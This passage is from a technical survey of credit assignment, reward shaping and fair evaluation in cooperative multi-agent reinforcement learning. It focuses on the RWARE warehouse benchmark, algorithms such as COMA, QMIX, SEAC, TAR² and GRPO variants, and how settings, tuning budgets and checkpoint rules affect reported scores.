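For example, suppose two foragers are standing beside an item worth 1 that they must collect together, and agent 1 tries to collect with probability 0.2. If agent 2 is trying to collect, agent 1's baseline is 0.2, so collecting gets a credit of +0.8 and every other action gets −0.2. If agent 2 is doing something else, nothing agent 1 does at that step affects the reward, so all its actions get zero credit.

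Kuba and colleagues show that this baseline removes the factor n − 1 from their bound. The noise from the agent's own exploration remains, and it can be large when a rare action is much better than the rest. In their example, an agent has three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 100. The gradient estimate has a variance of 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with their own, which gives the rare actions more weight. Sparse-reward tasks often have this structure because the agent seldom takes the action that leads to the reward. When Kuba and colleagues added their baseline to a multi-agent version of PPO, the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell by two-thirds in one StarCraft battle but by only 9% in a simulated running task with six agents.

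None of these baselines helps until the team has found some rewards. A critic trained only on zero rewards learns to predict zero for every joint action, so the baseline and every agent's credit are also zero.

### Splitting the team's value

VDN and QMIX divide credit among the agents as they learn to predict the team's return. When VDN's sum of per-agent values is too low, the update raises the value of the action each agent took, even if one of them was idle. The division becomes more accurate over many episodes. If returns are high whenever robot 1 loads a requested shelf, whatever robot 2 does, the best fit puts the extra value on robot 1's action.

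A sum works badly when the reward depends on simultaneous actions. In a one-step version of the earlier foraging example, two agents each try to collect with probability p = 0.02, and the team receives a reward of 1 only if both do. The least-squares fit of a sum to these rewards gives joint collection a value of 2p − p², or about 0.04, instead of 1. Each agent's estimated value for collecting is only 0.02 higher than for not collecting, a difference that errors in the network can easily hide. The difference would grow if the agents collected more often, but while it is small, it does little to make them do so.

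QMIX can represent this reward exactly because its mixing network does not have to add the values, but it still has to learn from the rare joint successes. If the data contains none, both methods fit every value to zero.

*TAR2* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) argues that COMA needs denser feedback and that value decomposition works best when rewards are frequent. The reasoning above supports this view, but the paper's main experiments tested neither method.

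### Redistributing reward across time and agents

Kapoor and colleagues extended RUDDER's idea to teams. Their method, TAR², waits until the episode ends with a total reward R and then gives agent i the following reward for step t:

r_{i,t} = w_{i,t}^agent × w_t^time × R

The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step, so the team's total reward stays fixed. If the step in which robot 2 loads a shelf gets 0.3 of the credit, and robot 2 gets 0.9 of that, its reward for the step is 0.27R. A neural network learns the weights from complete episodes, taking the final outcome into account. Kapoor and colleagues also prove that the best policies do not change, even though each agent's total depends on the share it gets.

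The experiments used three scenarios from Google Research Football, a football simulator, and three from SMAClite, a lighter version of the StarCraft challenge. Both normally give frequent rewards. The experimenters instead added these up and gave the sum at the end of each episode. All the methods used MAPPO to train the policies.

TAR² learned faster and reached higher returns than two earlier redistribution methods, AREL and STAS, in all six scenarios. Dividing the reward equally among all steps and agents led to an early plateau. In football, TAR² did about as well as or better than MAPPO with the original frequent rewards. Kapoor and colleagues present these results as learning curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

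The rewards in these experiments were delayed but not sparse. Partial successes counted towards the final sum, so episodes ended with many different totals for the network to learn from. In the smallest warehouse, by contrast, a random team ends about 19 episodes in 20 with a total of zero. The experiments are good evidence that redistribution helps with delay but weak evidence that it helps with sparseness.

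*Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another method for sparse team rewards. It builds on episodic memory, a store of past experience that guides which behaviour to encourage. According to the paper, indiscriminate incentives can trap the agents in a mediocre routine, so the method filters out misleading ones. The memory is of little use until the team has had some successes to store.

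### Learning from a teammate's success

Each reward is more useful for credit assignment if several agents can learn from it. In Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC), a method by Christianos and colleagues, each robot keeps its own policy but also learns from its teammates' steps. Because the teammates follow different policies, the algorithm weights each shared step by π_i(a | o) / π_k(a | o). The numerator is the probability that the learning robot would have chosen the action given the same observation, and the denominator is the probability for the teammate that took it. If these are 0.2 and 0.4, the step has a weight of 0.5.

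A simpler option is parameter sharing, in which all the robots use one network. Any delivery then changes the whole team's policy, and the algorithm needs no correction because all the data come from the current policy. However, robots with the same observation have the same action probabilities, which makes it harder for them to develop different habits.

Christianos and colleagues compared both options with fully separate learners. In the hardest of their four warehouse tasks, SEAC's final return was about 70% higher than the separate learners' and 160% higher than the shared network's. The shared network's return was therefore about a third lower than the separate learners'. Like SEAC, the shared network had learned from the whole team's data, so the amount of data cannot explain its lower return. In a pursuit task where at least two of three predators had to corner their prey together,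 only SEAC learned.

For the warehouse, Christianos and colleagues tuned the settings only with separate learners and then used them for all three methods, so the shared network might have done better with its own settings. Sharing experience made less difference when they tried it with Q-learning. It also assumes that what works for one agent is useful to the others, which is reasonable for identical robots but less so for a team with specialised roles.

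### Language models rewarded only at the end

Developers face the same problem when they train language models to act as agents, for example to find, heat and put away an object in a simulated house. The model often gets one reward at the end of the task, 1 for success and 0 for failure. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times. Every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, which is that attempt's reward minus the mean reward across the attempts, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

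If every attempt fails, each reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. With a success rate of 1% and eight attempts per group, this happens 92% of the time.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called TriGRPO, which also compares each attempt with a running average of past results on the same task and on similar tasks. If the model usually succeeds 40% of the time on similar tasks, a group of failures now gets negative advantages. This discourages what the model tried but does not identify a better action. To find one, TriGRPO uses successful attempts at the same task. When the model reaches a state that a successful attempt passed through and is about to act differently, TriGRPO starts a branch with the action from the successful attempt and compares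 the two outcomes.

A model with 3 billion parameters succeeded on 93.8% of ALFWorld's simulated household tasks when trained with TriGRPO and 72.9% when trained with GRPO. TriGRPO's success rate fell to 81.9% without the comparison to past results and to 89.8% without credit from the branches. Each figure is the mean of the best checkpoints from three seeds, so it overstates what a typical checkpoint would achieve.

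TriGRPO improved most on GRPO in tasks where rewards were rarest. Zhao and colleagues sorted 128 held-out tasks by how often the untrained model succeeded in 64 attempts. On the 40 tasks where it never succeeded, GRPO reached a success rate of 38.1% after training and TriGRPO reached 70.6%. On the 38 tasks where it succeeded more than 20% of the time, both reached 94.1%. A model with a true success rate of almost 5% could still fail all 64 attempts, so the hardest group probably includes tasks that were difficult but not out of reach. GRPO's progress on that group presumably came from practice on easier tasks, which a warehouse team training on a single task does not have.

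*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of language models on a shared reward. Each team was four copies of a small model that worked at the same time and could message one another. Eight teams attempted each problem, and every piece of text a team's members generated got the same advantage, based on how the team did relative to the other seven. The method relies on this comparison to reinforce behaviour that is more common in the successful teams, and does not try to separate the members' contributions.

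In one task, each agent held a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the full sorted list. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct answer. An agent's own number was useful only to its teammates, so agents with individual rewards had no reason to share it and learned not to. This was a drawback of individual rewards, even though they may reduce the noise that teammates' actions add to each agent's reward. In a second task, where any agent could find the exit from a maze of rooms alone, the two kinds of reward worked about equally well.

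The maze task also shows how much this kind of training depends on early successes. Jha and colleagues trained the models on demonstrations before using reinforcement learning. Without the demonstrations, the success rate stayed much lower, and the teams had no significant advantage over models trained alone. The study had only one training run per condition. Its six seeds varied the evaluation of the finished models, so its error bars don't include variation between training runs.

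Other papers have returned to crediting individual agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the difference reward, comparing the team's result with the result after removing one model. *COSAC* (2026) tested a related method on teams of four models that answered science questions in turn and were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer. The method's reward averaged 0.721 over training, compared with 0.663 for a multi-agent version of GRPO. The final rewards were 0.910 and 0.838, with overlapping error ranges, and the GRPO version had the higher final mean under another version of the reward. The test used only ten questions, too few to establish how much individual credit helps.

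## Fixing the task and its reward before comparing

Experimenters choose settings that partly determine how rare rewards are and how late they arrive. RWARE has six that matter most, and research groups have set them differently while using the same name for the task. Experimenters can also add rewards during training. A comparison of algorithms is fair only if these choices are the same for all of them, and readers need to know the choices to interpret the scores.

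### Settings that change how often the reward comes

| Setting | Usual values | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Map size, in cells | tiny 10×11, small 10×20, medium 16×20, large 16×29 | Rarer on larger maps |
| Number of robots | 2 or 4 | More frequent with more robots |
| Number of requested shelves | Equal to the number of robots; "easy" doubles it, "hard" halves it | More frequent with more requests |
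| Sensor range | 1 cell in each direction | No effect on a random team, but affects learning |
| Episode length | 500 steps | Shorter episodes are less likely to contain a reward |
| Individual or shared reward | Individual, often summed into a shared one | Same team total, but each robot gets a shared reward more often |

Suppose robots acting at random occasionally carry a shelf to the goal. If R of the warehouse's M shelves are requested, the delivered shelf is a requested one with probability R/M, so the rate of successful deliveries is roughly proportional to the number of robots times R. With two robots, the easy, default and hard settings have four, two and one requests, so a random team should score about four times as often on easy as on hard. By default, doubling the team also doubles the requests, which should roughly quadruple the rate if the robots don't block each other.

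A larger map has more shelves and longer trips. The five algorithms that learned nothing in the warehouse experiments of Papoudakis and colleagues provide a rough measure of how this affects returns. Their returns averaged 0.29 with two robots in the tiny warehouse, 0.70 with four robots there, and 0.14 with four robots in the small warehouse. Each algorithm's figure is its best result from 41 evaluations, which inflates the lowest returns most, so the true ratios between these settings are probably larger.

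The map can also change the measured gap between two algorithms. In the four-robot experiments by Christianos and colleagues, SEAC's return was 12% higher than that of separate learners in the tiny warehouse and 74% higher in the small one.

Changing the sensor range doesn't affect a random team, which ignores its observations, so the random-policy check cannot detect the change. A range of 3 widens a robot's view from 3 by 3 cells to 7 by 7. The robot can then find a requested shelf with less searching, but its observation grows from 71 numbers to 351, adding both useful and irrelevant information for the network to process.

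Episode length affects both the chance of a reward and the size of the return. A random team that delivers once every 10,000 steps earns a reward in about 5% of 500-step episodes but in at most about 0.5% of 50-step episodes. The true figure for 50-step episodes is lower because the robots start each episode without a shelf.

Sharing the reward leaves the team's total unchanged, as long as experimenters count each delivery once. Adding up the shared rewards in a team of four robots would count each delivery four times. If the four are equally good, each gets a reward four times as often as it would from its own deliveries alone, but three out of four of those rewards come from a teammate's delivery.

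Christianos and colleagues trained SEAC on individual rewards but gave QMIX the summed reward, because QMIX requires a shared one. They acknowledge that the summed reward could make learning harder. QMIX scored 0.00 in both four-robot warehouses. The different reward is unlikely to explain the whole gap between SEAC and QMIX. When Papoudakis and colleagues gave every algorithm the shared reward, QMIX still failed, while MAPPO reached 49.42 with four robots in the tiny warehouse.

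### One name for several tasks

RWARE's task names contain only some of these settings. The name rware-tiny-4ag-hard-v2 gives the map size, the number of robots, the request setting and the version, but not the sensor range, the episode length or the type of reward. Experimenters can also override the settings without changing the name. An example in *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)* creates rware-tiny-2ag-v2 with a sensor range of 3 and six requests. By default, that task has a range of 1 and two requests, so a random team should score about three times as often in the modified task.

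Published experiments vary just as much. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) used the same tiny and small maps as earlier studies, also with two and four robots, but on the hard setting. With two robots, this setting has only one requested shelf at a time, so often only one robot has anything to deliver, even in a well-trained team.

In *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), robots worked in warehouses with shelf blocks 3 to 10 cells high, had a 5 by 5 view that turned with them, and received individual rewards. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) includes a version with continuous movement in which the robots observe where every shelf is and which ones are requested, so they do not have to search.

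*Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed the reward. A robot got 0.5 for delivering a shelf and another 0.5 for returning it to its original place, and its teammate got 0.125 each time. One delivery therefore added 0.625 to the team's total and a round trip added 1.25, so the total no longer equalled the number of deliveries. Episodes lasted 50 steps. The paper calls its environment an adapted version, but a reader who saw only "RWARE" in a results table could easily miss the difference.

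### Versions and ports

The release notes for RWARE 2.0.0, which SourceForge (2024) dates to 22 July 2024, list a fix to the choice of the next requested shelf, which the random seed had not controlled. Earlier code used a Python set, which has no guaranteed order, so the same random draw could select different shelves in two runs with the same seed. The runs could then diverge after the first delivery.

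The repair should not change how often the team scores, because the new request is still chosen at random from the shelves not already requested. However, the repair matters for reproducing a run exactly. Version 2.0.0 also moved the simulator to Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, and its task names end in v2 instead of v1. An archived copy of the simulator, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning environment*, keeps the code its makers used in their own publications. Version 1 also had several releases, so "version 1" alone does not fully describe the simulator. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of marlware* lists custom layouts and variable shelf-block heights as additions in version 1.0.3.

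The original and its ports can differ more. Jumanji, a collection of simulators from the company InstaDeep, includes a faster reimplementation of it. According to InstaDeep's *RobotWarehouse Environment*, an episode in this version ends when two robots collide or a robot takes an invalid action, whereas the original only cancels the blocked robot's move.

Suppose a team has a 1% chance of a collision at each step. Under Jumanji's rule, its episodes last about 100 steps on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 reach step 500. Each collision also erases any progress towards a delivery, because the next episode starts with the robots in new random positions. A team that has never scored has no reason to avoid collisions, since short and long episodes both return zero.

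Mava's *Differences in performance using Jumanji's version of RWARE*, a documentation page for InstaDeep's library of multi-agent algorithms, describes the port as apparently harder than the original. It reports that agents more easily get stuck in behaviour that always ends episodes early. To investigate, the developers trained IPPO and MAPPO on a modified port in which several robots could occupy one cell. This removed the early endings but also the traffic jams, so the modified port still differed from the original task.

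The port's default task, RobotWarehouse-v0, has four robots and a floor plan that matches the original's small map, but it has eight requests, so its closest counterpart is rware-small-4ag-easy, not rware-small-4ag. EnvPool, another collection of simulators, also offers a task called RobotWarehouse-v0.

Before relying on a port, an evaluator can run a team of randomly acting agents in both versions and compare the number of deliveries per 10,000 steps. Deliveries per episode would mislead if one version ends episodes early. The evaluator also needs to account for invalid actions. Jumanji gives each agent a list of its legal actions, and an algorithm that uses the list will end fewer episodes early than one that ignores it.

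A short description of a task could be sufficient: RWARE 2.0.0, rware-tiny-4ag-v2, four requests, sensor range 1, 500 steps, individual rewards summed and given to every robot, no shaping. Differences in these settings can produce score gaps between papers that have nothing to do with the algorithms.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Reward shaping gives the learner additional rewards during training, such as one for picking up the right shelf, so that it gets feedback before its first delivery. However, the learner may learn to collect the additional rewards instead of doing the task.

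Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. The experimenter chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to every state. When the environment moves from state s to state s′, the learner receives its normal reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back takes it away. Suppose a robot's potential is 0.5 while it carries a requested shelf and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99.

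| Event | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| The robot loads a requested shelf | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = +0.495 |
| It carries the shelf for one more step | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 |
| It puts the shelf down without delivering it | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| It delivers the shelf | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, plus the normal reward of 1 |

If the robot loads the shelf and puts it down on the next step, it gains 0.495 and then loses 0.5. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, which cancels the gain. If the robot carries the shelf for more steps before putting it down, the gain and losses still cancel, counting the small losses along the way.

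When the discounted shaping rewards are added up over a whole episode of T steps, the potentials of all states between the first and last cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected discounted return then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) states the same result in terms of action values, which change by an amount that does not depend on the action.

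The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. If the potential is still 0.5 when time runs out, a robot can load a requested shelf on the last step and keep the 0.495.

The shaping formula also has to use the learner's discount factor. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1 in the formula and 0.95 in most of its learners, which breaks the guarantee, though it described the practical effect as negligible. In the warehouse example, if the formula used 1 and the learner used 0.99, a robot would gain 0.005 each time it loaded a shelf and put it straight down.

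For teams, the guarantee usually concerns Nash equilibria. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. It also proves that any other form of shaping may change the equilibria in some environment.

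This does not guarantee that the team will find a good equilibrium. In a foraging task where two agents must collect an item together, neither agent trying is an equilibrium, because an agent that tries alone gains nothing. Shaping leaves that equilibrium in place. It can make the team more or less likely to end up there, and *SAT-MARL* notes that performance may improve or worsen.

The potential may also change during training, as long as each state is given the potential that applied when it was visited. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this to reward agents according to estimates of their contributions, which it updates as they learn.

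### How a careless bonus goes wrong

Suppose an experimenter instead gives a robot 0.1 whenever it loads a requested shelf and deducts nothing when it puts the shelf down. A robot under a requested shelf can load it and put it down 250 times in a 500-step episode, for a total of 25. A robot that makes a delivery and returns the shelf every 31 steps, as in the earlier example, completes 16 deliveries, for a total of 17.6 including the bonuses. Repeated loading earns more reward whenever the bonus is above about 0.07.

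The learner is also likely to find the loop first. Loading a requested shelf is only part of a delivery, so it happens by chance more often than a complete delivery does. Once the learner has found the loop, each repetition brings another reward almost immediately.

Learned reward shaping can fail in a similar way. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the original reward with one from a network trained to rank pairs of episodes in the same order as the sparse reward. Training alternates between this network and the agents. Abboud and Gal prove that in a deterministic environment, a replacement that ranks all episodes in the same order as the original reward preserves each agent's best responses to its teammates, and therefore the Nash equilibria. A network trained on a limited set of episodes can only approximate that condition. In their pathfinding experiments, agents that explored too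 little fell into cycles of poor behaviour, which the learned reward then reinforced. More exploration reduced the problem.

Another option is to gradually reduce the weight of the shaping reward to zero during training. The agents then finish on the original reward, but a team that has learned to load and unload a shelf still has to unlearn this behavior before training ends.

### Same shaping, original score

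An experimenter who uses shaping should train every algorithm with the same shaping and score them all on the original reward. If only one algorithm gets a loading bonus, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the algorithm. When a study evaluates the shaping method itself, the baselines should include a simple alternative. Abboud and Gal compared ARMS with potential-based shaping and with no shaping, using IPPO and MAPPO as the learners.

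Scoring on the original reward matters even when the shaping is potential-based. The shaping rewards cancel only when discounted, but experimenters usually report undiscounted returns. In the example above, a robot that takes 100 steps to bring a loaded shelf to the goal loses 0.5 in undiscounted shaping rewards, so its delivery would count for half as much as it should.

An experiment in *Coordination Matters* shows what separating the two rewards can reveal. It used the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), a simulator in which agents choose tasks on a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one gets it and the others stand idle for that step. The experimenters trained three algorithms with five agents and 12 tasks, using the reward

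r_train = r_task − λN_loss

N_loss is the number of agents that lost such a conflict at that step. With λ = 0, the agents trained on the ordinary task reward, and with λ = 1, each lost conflict reduced the team's reward by 1. Training budgets, seeds and layouts were the same in both conditions, and the final scores excluded the penalty.

The penalty reduced the conflict rate by 22.4% for FDQN, a centralised Q-learning method, by 11.7% for QMIX and by 3.8% for IQL. Task return changed by less than 0.4% for all three. Returns without the penalty were between about 488 and 504, so a 0.4% change is about 2 points, which is within the 95% margins of error of 2 to 3 points. A score that included the penalty would have mixed a real change in behaviour with a change in the scoring rule.

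The result may depend on the size of the penalty. A penalty of 1 is small because a completed task is worth about 30 early in an episode, and more as the team completes others. A larger penalty could make agents avoid useful tasks that a teammate might also choose. The penalty is not potential-based, so it could change which policies are best. STAT also gives a positive or negative reward at every step, so the experiment tests separating training from scoring, not shaping under sparse rewards.

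### Does shaping defeat the purpose of a sparse-reward benchmark?

Papoudakis and colleagues built RWARE and LBF because they thought multi-agent research had too few hard exploration problems. In RWARE, a bonus for loading requested shelves removes part of the exploration problem, because the agents no longer have to find out for themselves that loading is useful.

More helpful potentials contain more of the solution. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the optimal value of each state, which is the expected return of the best policy from there. With that potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the learner can judge each action immediately. However, computing this potential amounts to solving the task. Rougher potentials, such as one based on the distance to the nearest requested shelf, contain less of the solution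 but still give the robots information they would otherwise have to discover.

The case for shaping is strongest when no algorithm scores at all. None of the six algorithms that Christianos and colleagues tested learned to win the StarCraft battle with a reward only at the end, so the task was of little use for ranking them. With shaping, researchers might at least see which teams coordinate well once they know what to aim for. A developer who wants a working warehouse team also has little reason to avoid shaping during training. Abboud and Gal point out that sparse rewards are often easier to specify than dense ones, and a developer who trains with a shaped reward can still measure success with the sparse one. The adapted warehouse with rewards for returning shelves came from a study of communication, whose experimenters changed the reward to simplify credit assignment because they were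 not studying it.

The objection is decisive when a paper claims that an algorithm can cope with sparse rewards, because shaping removes that difficulty. It is much weaker when the claim is about coordination, provided the paper presents the shaped version as a separate task. Raising the number of requests also makes rewards more frequent, without telling the robots how to earn them, but it makes it less important for them to go after different shelves.

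Rankings from a task with shaped rewards may not carry over to the original task. Papoudakis and colleagues found that VDN and QMIX matched or beat the other algorithms on most tasks outside RWARE. They attribute the two algorithms' failure in RWARE to its infrequent rewards. If that explanation is right, shaping would help VDN and QMIX more than it helps MAPPO, and could reverse the ranking. An evaluator who uses shaping should therefore also train every algorithm without it, even if some score zero.

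## Setting training budgets and tuning fairly

After choosing a task, an evaluator must decide how many steps to train each algorithm, how many hyperparameter settings to try, and which policy from each run to report as its result. In RWARE, these decisions can change the ranking. IPPO beat QMIX by a factor of more than 100 in one benchmark, but QMIX beat IPPO in a student project on the same map.

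### The 2021 benchmark

Papoudakis and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five seeds per task. They tuned each algorithm separately on one task in each environment, then used the best settings for that environment's other tasks. For RWARE, the tuning task was the tiny warehouse with four robots. They trained every combination of settings with three seeds and kept the one with the highest average return.

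In the final runs, they tested each team at 41 points during training, for 100 episodes each time. The table gives their results on the tuning task. The highest return is the largest five-run mean at any test point, and the average return covers all 41 points.

| Algorithm | Data | Training steps | Highest return | Average over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | On-policy | 40 million | 49.42 | 40.17 |
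| MAA2C | On-policy | 40 million | 32.50 | 14.39 |
| IPPO | On-policy | 40 million | 31.82 | 22.68 |
| IA2C | On-policy | 40 million | 26.34 | 10.30 |
| COMA | On-policy | 40 million | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| VDN | Off-policy | 4 million | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| IQL | Off-policy | 4 million | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| MADDPG | Off-policy | 4 million | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| QMIX | Off-policy | 4 million | 0.30 | 0.10 |

MAA2C and IA2C are simpler counterparts of MAPPO and IPPO that train on each batch of data only once. MADDPG gives each agent a policy and a critic that estimates the value of the team's joint action.

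Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition methods need dense enough rewards to learn how to divide the team's value among the agents. The table is consistent with that, but IQL and MADDPG also failed, and they don't decompose a team value. All four algorithms trained for 4 million steps failed, while four of the five trained for 40 million learned. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because COMA trained for 40 million and still scored close to zero. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's estimates of each agent's credit had very high variance.

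### The tenfold step rule

Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy algorithms ten times as many training steps as off-policy algorithms, to compensate for off-policy algorithms' ability to reuse stored data. They argued that this was fair because on-policy training is not generally slower in wall-clock time if the simulator is reasonably fast.

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) adopted the rule in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* after surveying 75 papers. They suggest defaults of 2 million steps for off-policy algorithms and 20 million for on-policy ones. The lower figure was the most common choice in those papers, and they note that it mostly reflects early work on the StarCraft challenge, where rewards are normally frequent.

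The tenfold rule makes sense if the main difficulty is learning from the data, but it is harder to defend if the main difficulty is finding a reward, because a replay buffer can only repeat deliveries that have already happened. Suppose a team has a 0.0001 chance of a reward in each 500-step episode. An off-policy run of 4 million steps would find 0.8 rewards on average, and 45% of such runs would find none. An on-policy run of 40 million steps would find eight on average, and only about one in 3,000 would find none.

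A random pair of robots should make about 400 deliveries in the tiny warehouse in 4 million steps, so rewards there are not that rare. But QMIX acts mostly at random only while ε is high. Papoudakis and colleagues tried just two schedules for lowering ε, over 50,000 or 200,000 steps, and selected the shorter one. It lasts about 1% of the run, so by the earlier calculation the pair should make at most about five deliveries before exploration drops to its minimum.

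The search gave QMIX and IPPO the same number of trials, as the published ranges allow 192 combinations of settings for each. However, none of QMIX's combinations included a long period of exploration. If every combination scores close to zero, which one scores highest is largely due to chance, so QMIX's "tuned" settings may have been no better than the others.

### Equal steps with default settings

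*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* trained 11 algorithms in RWARE for the same 40 million steps each, with five seeds. The experimenters used the hard setting, which has half the usual number of requests, and did no extensive tuning. They ran QMIX, MAPPO, MAA2C and COMA with the defaults of a public code library, and the others with settings that their inventors had suggested for difficult tasks. They wanted their results to be comparable with published ones, and they report that preliminary tests showed no significant differences in performance.

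| Algorithm | Tiny, 2 robots | Tiny, 4 robots | Small, 4 robots | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 46 hours |
| MASER, built on QMIX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 64 hours |
| QPLEX | 0.61 | 11.73 | 0.94 | 65 hours |
| EMC, built on QPLEX | 1.66 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 457 hours |
| CDS, built on QPLEX | 4.00 | 27.37 | 4.11 | 74 hours |
| MAA2C | 2.25 | 6.87 | 1.38 | 9 hours |
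| EOI, built on MAA2C | 6.58 | 12.09 | 0.17 | 42 hours |
| MAPPO | 2.91 | 17.1 | 4.14 | 12 hours |

QPLEX and CDS, which learn a decomposed team value, both learned to deliver shelves in a warehouse where rewards should be rarer than in the 2021 tasks. QPLEX's mean of 11.73 has a margin of 10.81, so its runs must have differed widely, but random play could not produce a mean that high. Value decomposition therefore does not require denser rewards in general. QMIX with its default settings did not learn even with ten times as many steps.

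MASER, EMC, EOI and CDS all add a form of exploration. MASER sets the agents subgoals taken from stored experience, and EMC rewards them for curiosity. Both did badly, and EMC scored zero in the tiny four-robot warehouse, where QPLEX without the addition reached 11.73. The experimenters think this is because both methods guide exploration with value estimates, which are misleading when agents rarely see a reward. EOI encourages agents to behave differently from one another, and CDS does too, while also having them share useful experience. CDS improved on QPLEX in all three warehouses, and EOI improved on MAA2C in the two tiny ones. The failures of MASER and EMC are therefore evidence only against their particular ways of exploring.

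QMIX lowered ε over 50,000 steps, or 0.125% of the run, while QPLEX took 200,000 steps and used a different optimiser. Either difference could have contributed to the gap between their results. CDS learned with the same 50,000-step schedule as QMIX, so a short schedule does not prevent every value decomposition method from learning, but CDS has its own incentive to explore.

QMIX's score of 0.00 is also lower than a random team would probably get. One possible reason is that the default settings turn off random actions during tests. A robot whose highest-valued action is driving into an obstacle will then repeat it until the episode ends. When the 2021 benchmark tested QMIX on RWARE, it kept 5% of actions random, which can free a stuck robot.

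The defaults also make MAPPO's result hard to interpret. For MAPPO, the 2021 search had selected a network twice as wide as the default, a tenth of the bonus for randomness, and returns that add up ten actual rewards instead of five. In the tiny four-robot warehouse, MAPPO's return was 49.42 with those settings and 17.1 in the 2025 benchmark. Halving the number of requests must explain some of the drop, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the settings.

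Two newer methods, HAPPO and MAT-DEC, scored 24.07 and 27.85 on this task with settings their inventors recommended for hard problems. MAPPO might have matched them with its 2021 settings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when one algorithm gets a large tuning budget and another gets only default settings, the comparison measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality.

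### A student project with the opposite ranking

The coursework by Allman and colleagues suggests how sensitive QMIX is to its settings. With the longer exploration schedule and larger replay buffer described earlier, QMIX reached a return of 3.25 in the tiny two-robot warehouse, while their best version of IPPO reached 0.38. In the 2021 benchmark, QMIX scored 0.14 on the same map and IPPO scored 20.22.

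The students conclude that QMIX substantially outperforms independent learning, but their experiments do not support this. The IPPO version that scored 0.38 trained for only 5 million steps, a quarter of QMIX's budget. A plainer version trained for 20 million steps and scored 0.13. Their report lists tuned settings for QMIX but none for IPPO, and it omits the number of seeds and any measure of spread. It also gives the replay buffer size as 200,000 in one place and 32 episodes in another.

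Papoudakis and colleagues got 20.22 from IPPO, so the students' version was probably badly configured or stopped too early. The students' tuned QMIX reached only a sixth of that score. The useful comparison is between their QMIX runs, where QMIX began to learn only with the new settings and a longer run.

The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than the 2021 conclusion. QMIX does not learn RWARE with a short exploration schedule, even after 40 million steps on the hard setting. It seems to learn something with a longer schedule and other changes. However, no one has yet given QMIX and MAPPO equal steps and equally thorough tuning on the same warehouse task.

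### Which policy counts as the result

A training run produces a long series of policies, and later ones are not always better. Researchers usually report either the last policy or the best of those they tested at intervals. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a standard on-policy algorithm on simulated control tasks, the reported policy can be considerably worse than the best one the run produced.

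Researchers use at least four scoring rules:

- **Best average checkpoint.** They average the runs at each test point and report the highest average. Papoudakis and colleagues used this for their main results.
- **Each run's best policy.** They pick the best checkpoint separately for each run, then average. The 2025 benchmark did this with policies from late in training.
- **Final policy.** They score whatever the run ends with.
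- **Average over training.** They average every test from start to finish, so early learning counts as well as the level reached.

The rule for summarizing a training run can change how algorithms rank. In the table from the 2021 benchmark, MAA2C has a slightly higher best return than IPPO (32.50 to 31.82), but IPPO has a higher average return over training (22.68 to 14.39) because it learned faster and MAA2C eventually caught up.

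An average over training can also hide a late start. A team that delivers nothing for the first half of training and 40 shelves per episode after that averages 20, the same as a team that delivers 20 throughout. A developer who only needs a good policy at the end would much prefer the first team.

### Why picking the best favours noisy algorithms

Suppose two teams, one steady and one erratic, both average exactly 10 deliveries per episode at every checkpoint. The steady team's deliveries per episode have a standard deviation of 2.5. The erratic team delivers 20 shelves in half its episodes and gets stuck and delivers none in the other half, for a standard deviation of 10. If an experimenter tests each team at 41 checkpoints, with 25 episodes per checkpoint, the measured averages have standard deviations of 0.5 for the steady team and 2 for the erratic one.

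The highest of 41 independent measurements lies, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations above the true value. With five runs of each algorithm, the four rules give roughly these scores:

| Scoring rule | Steady team | Erratic team |
|---|---|---|
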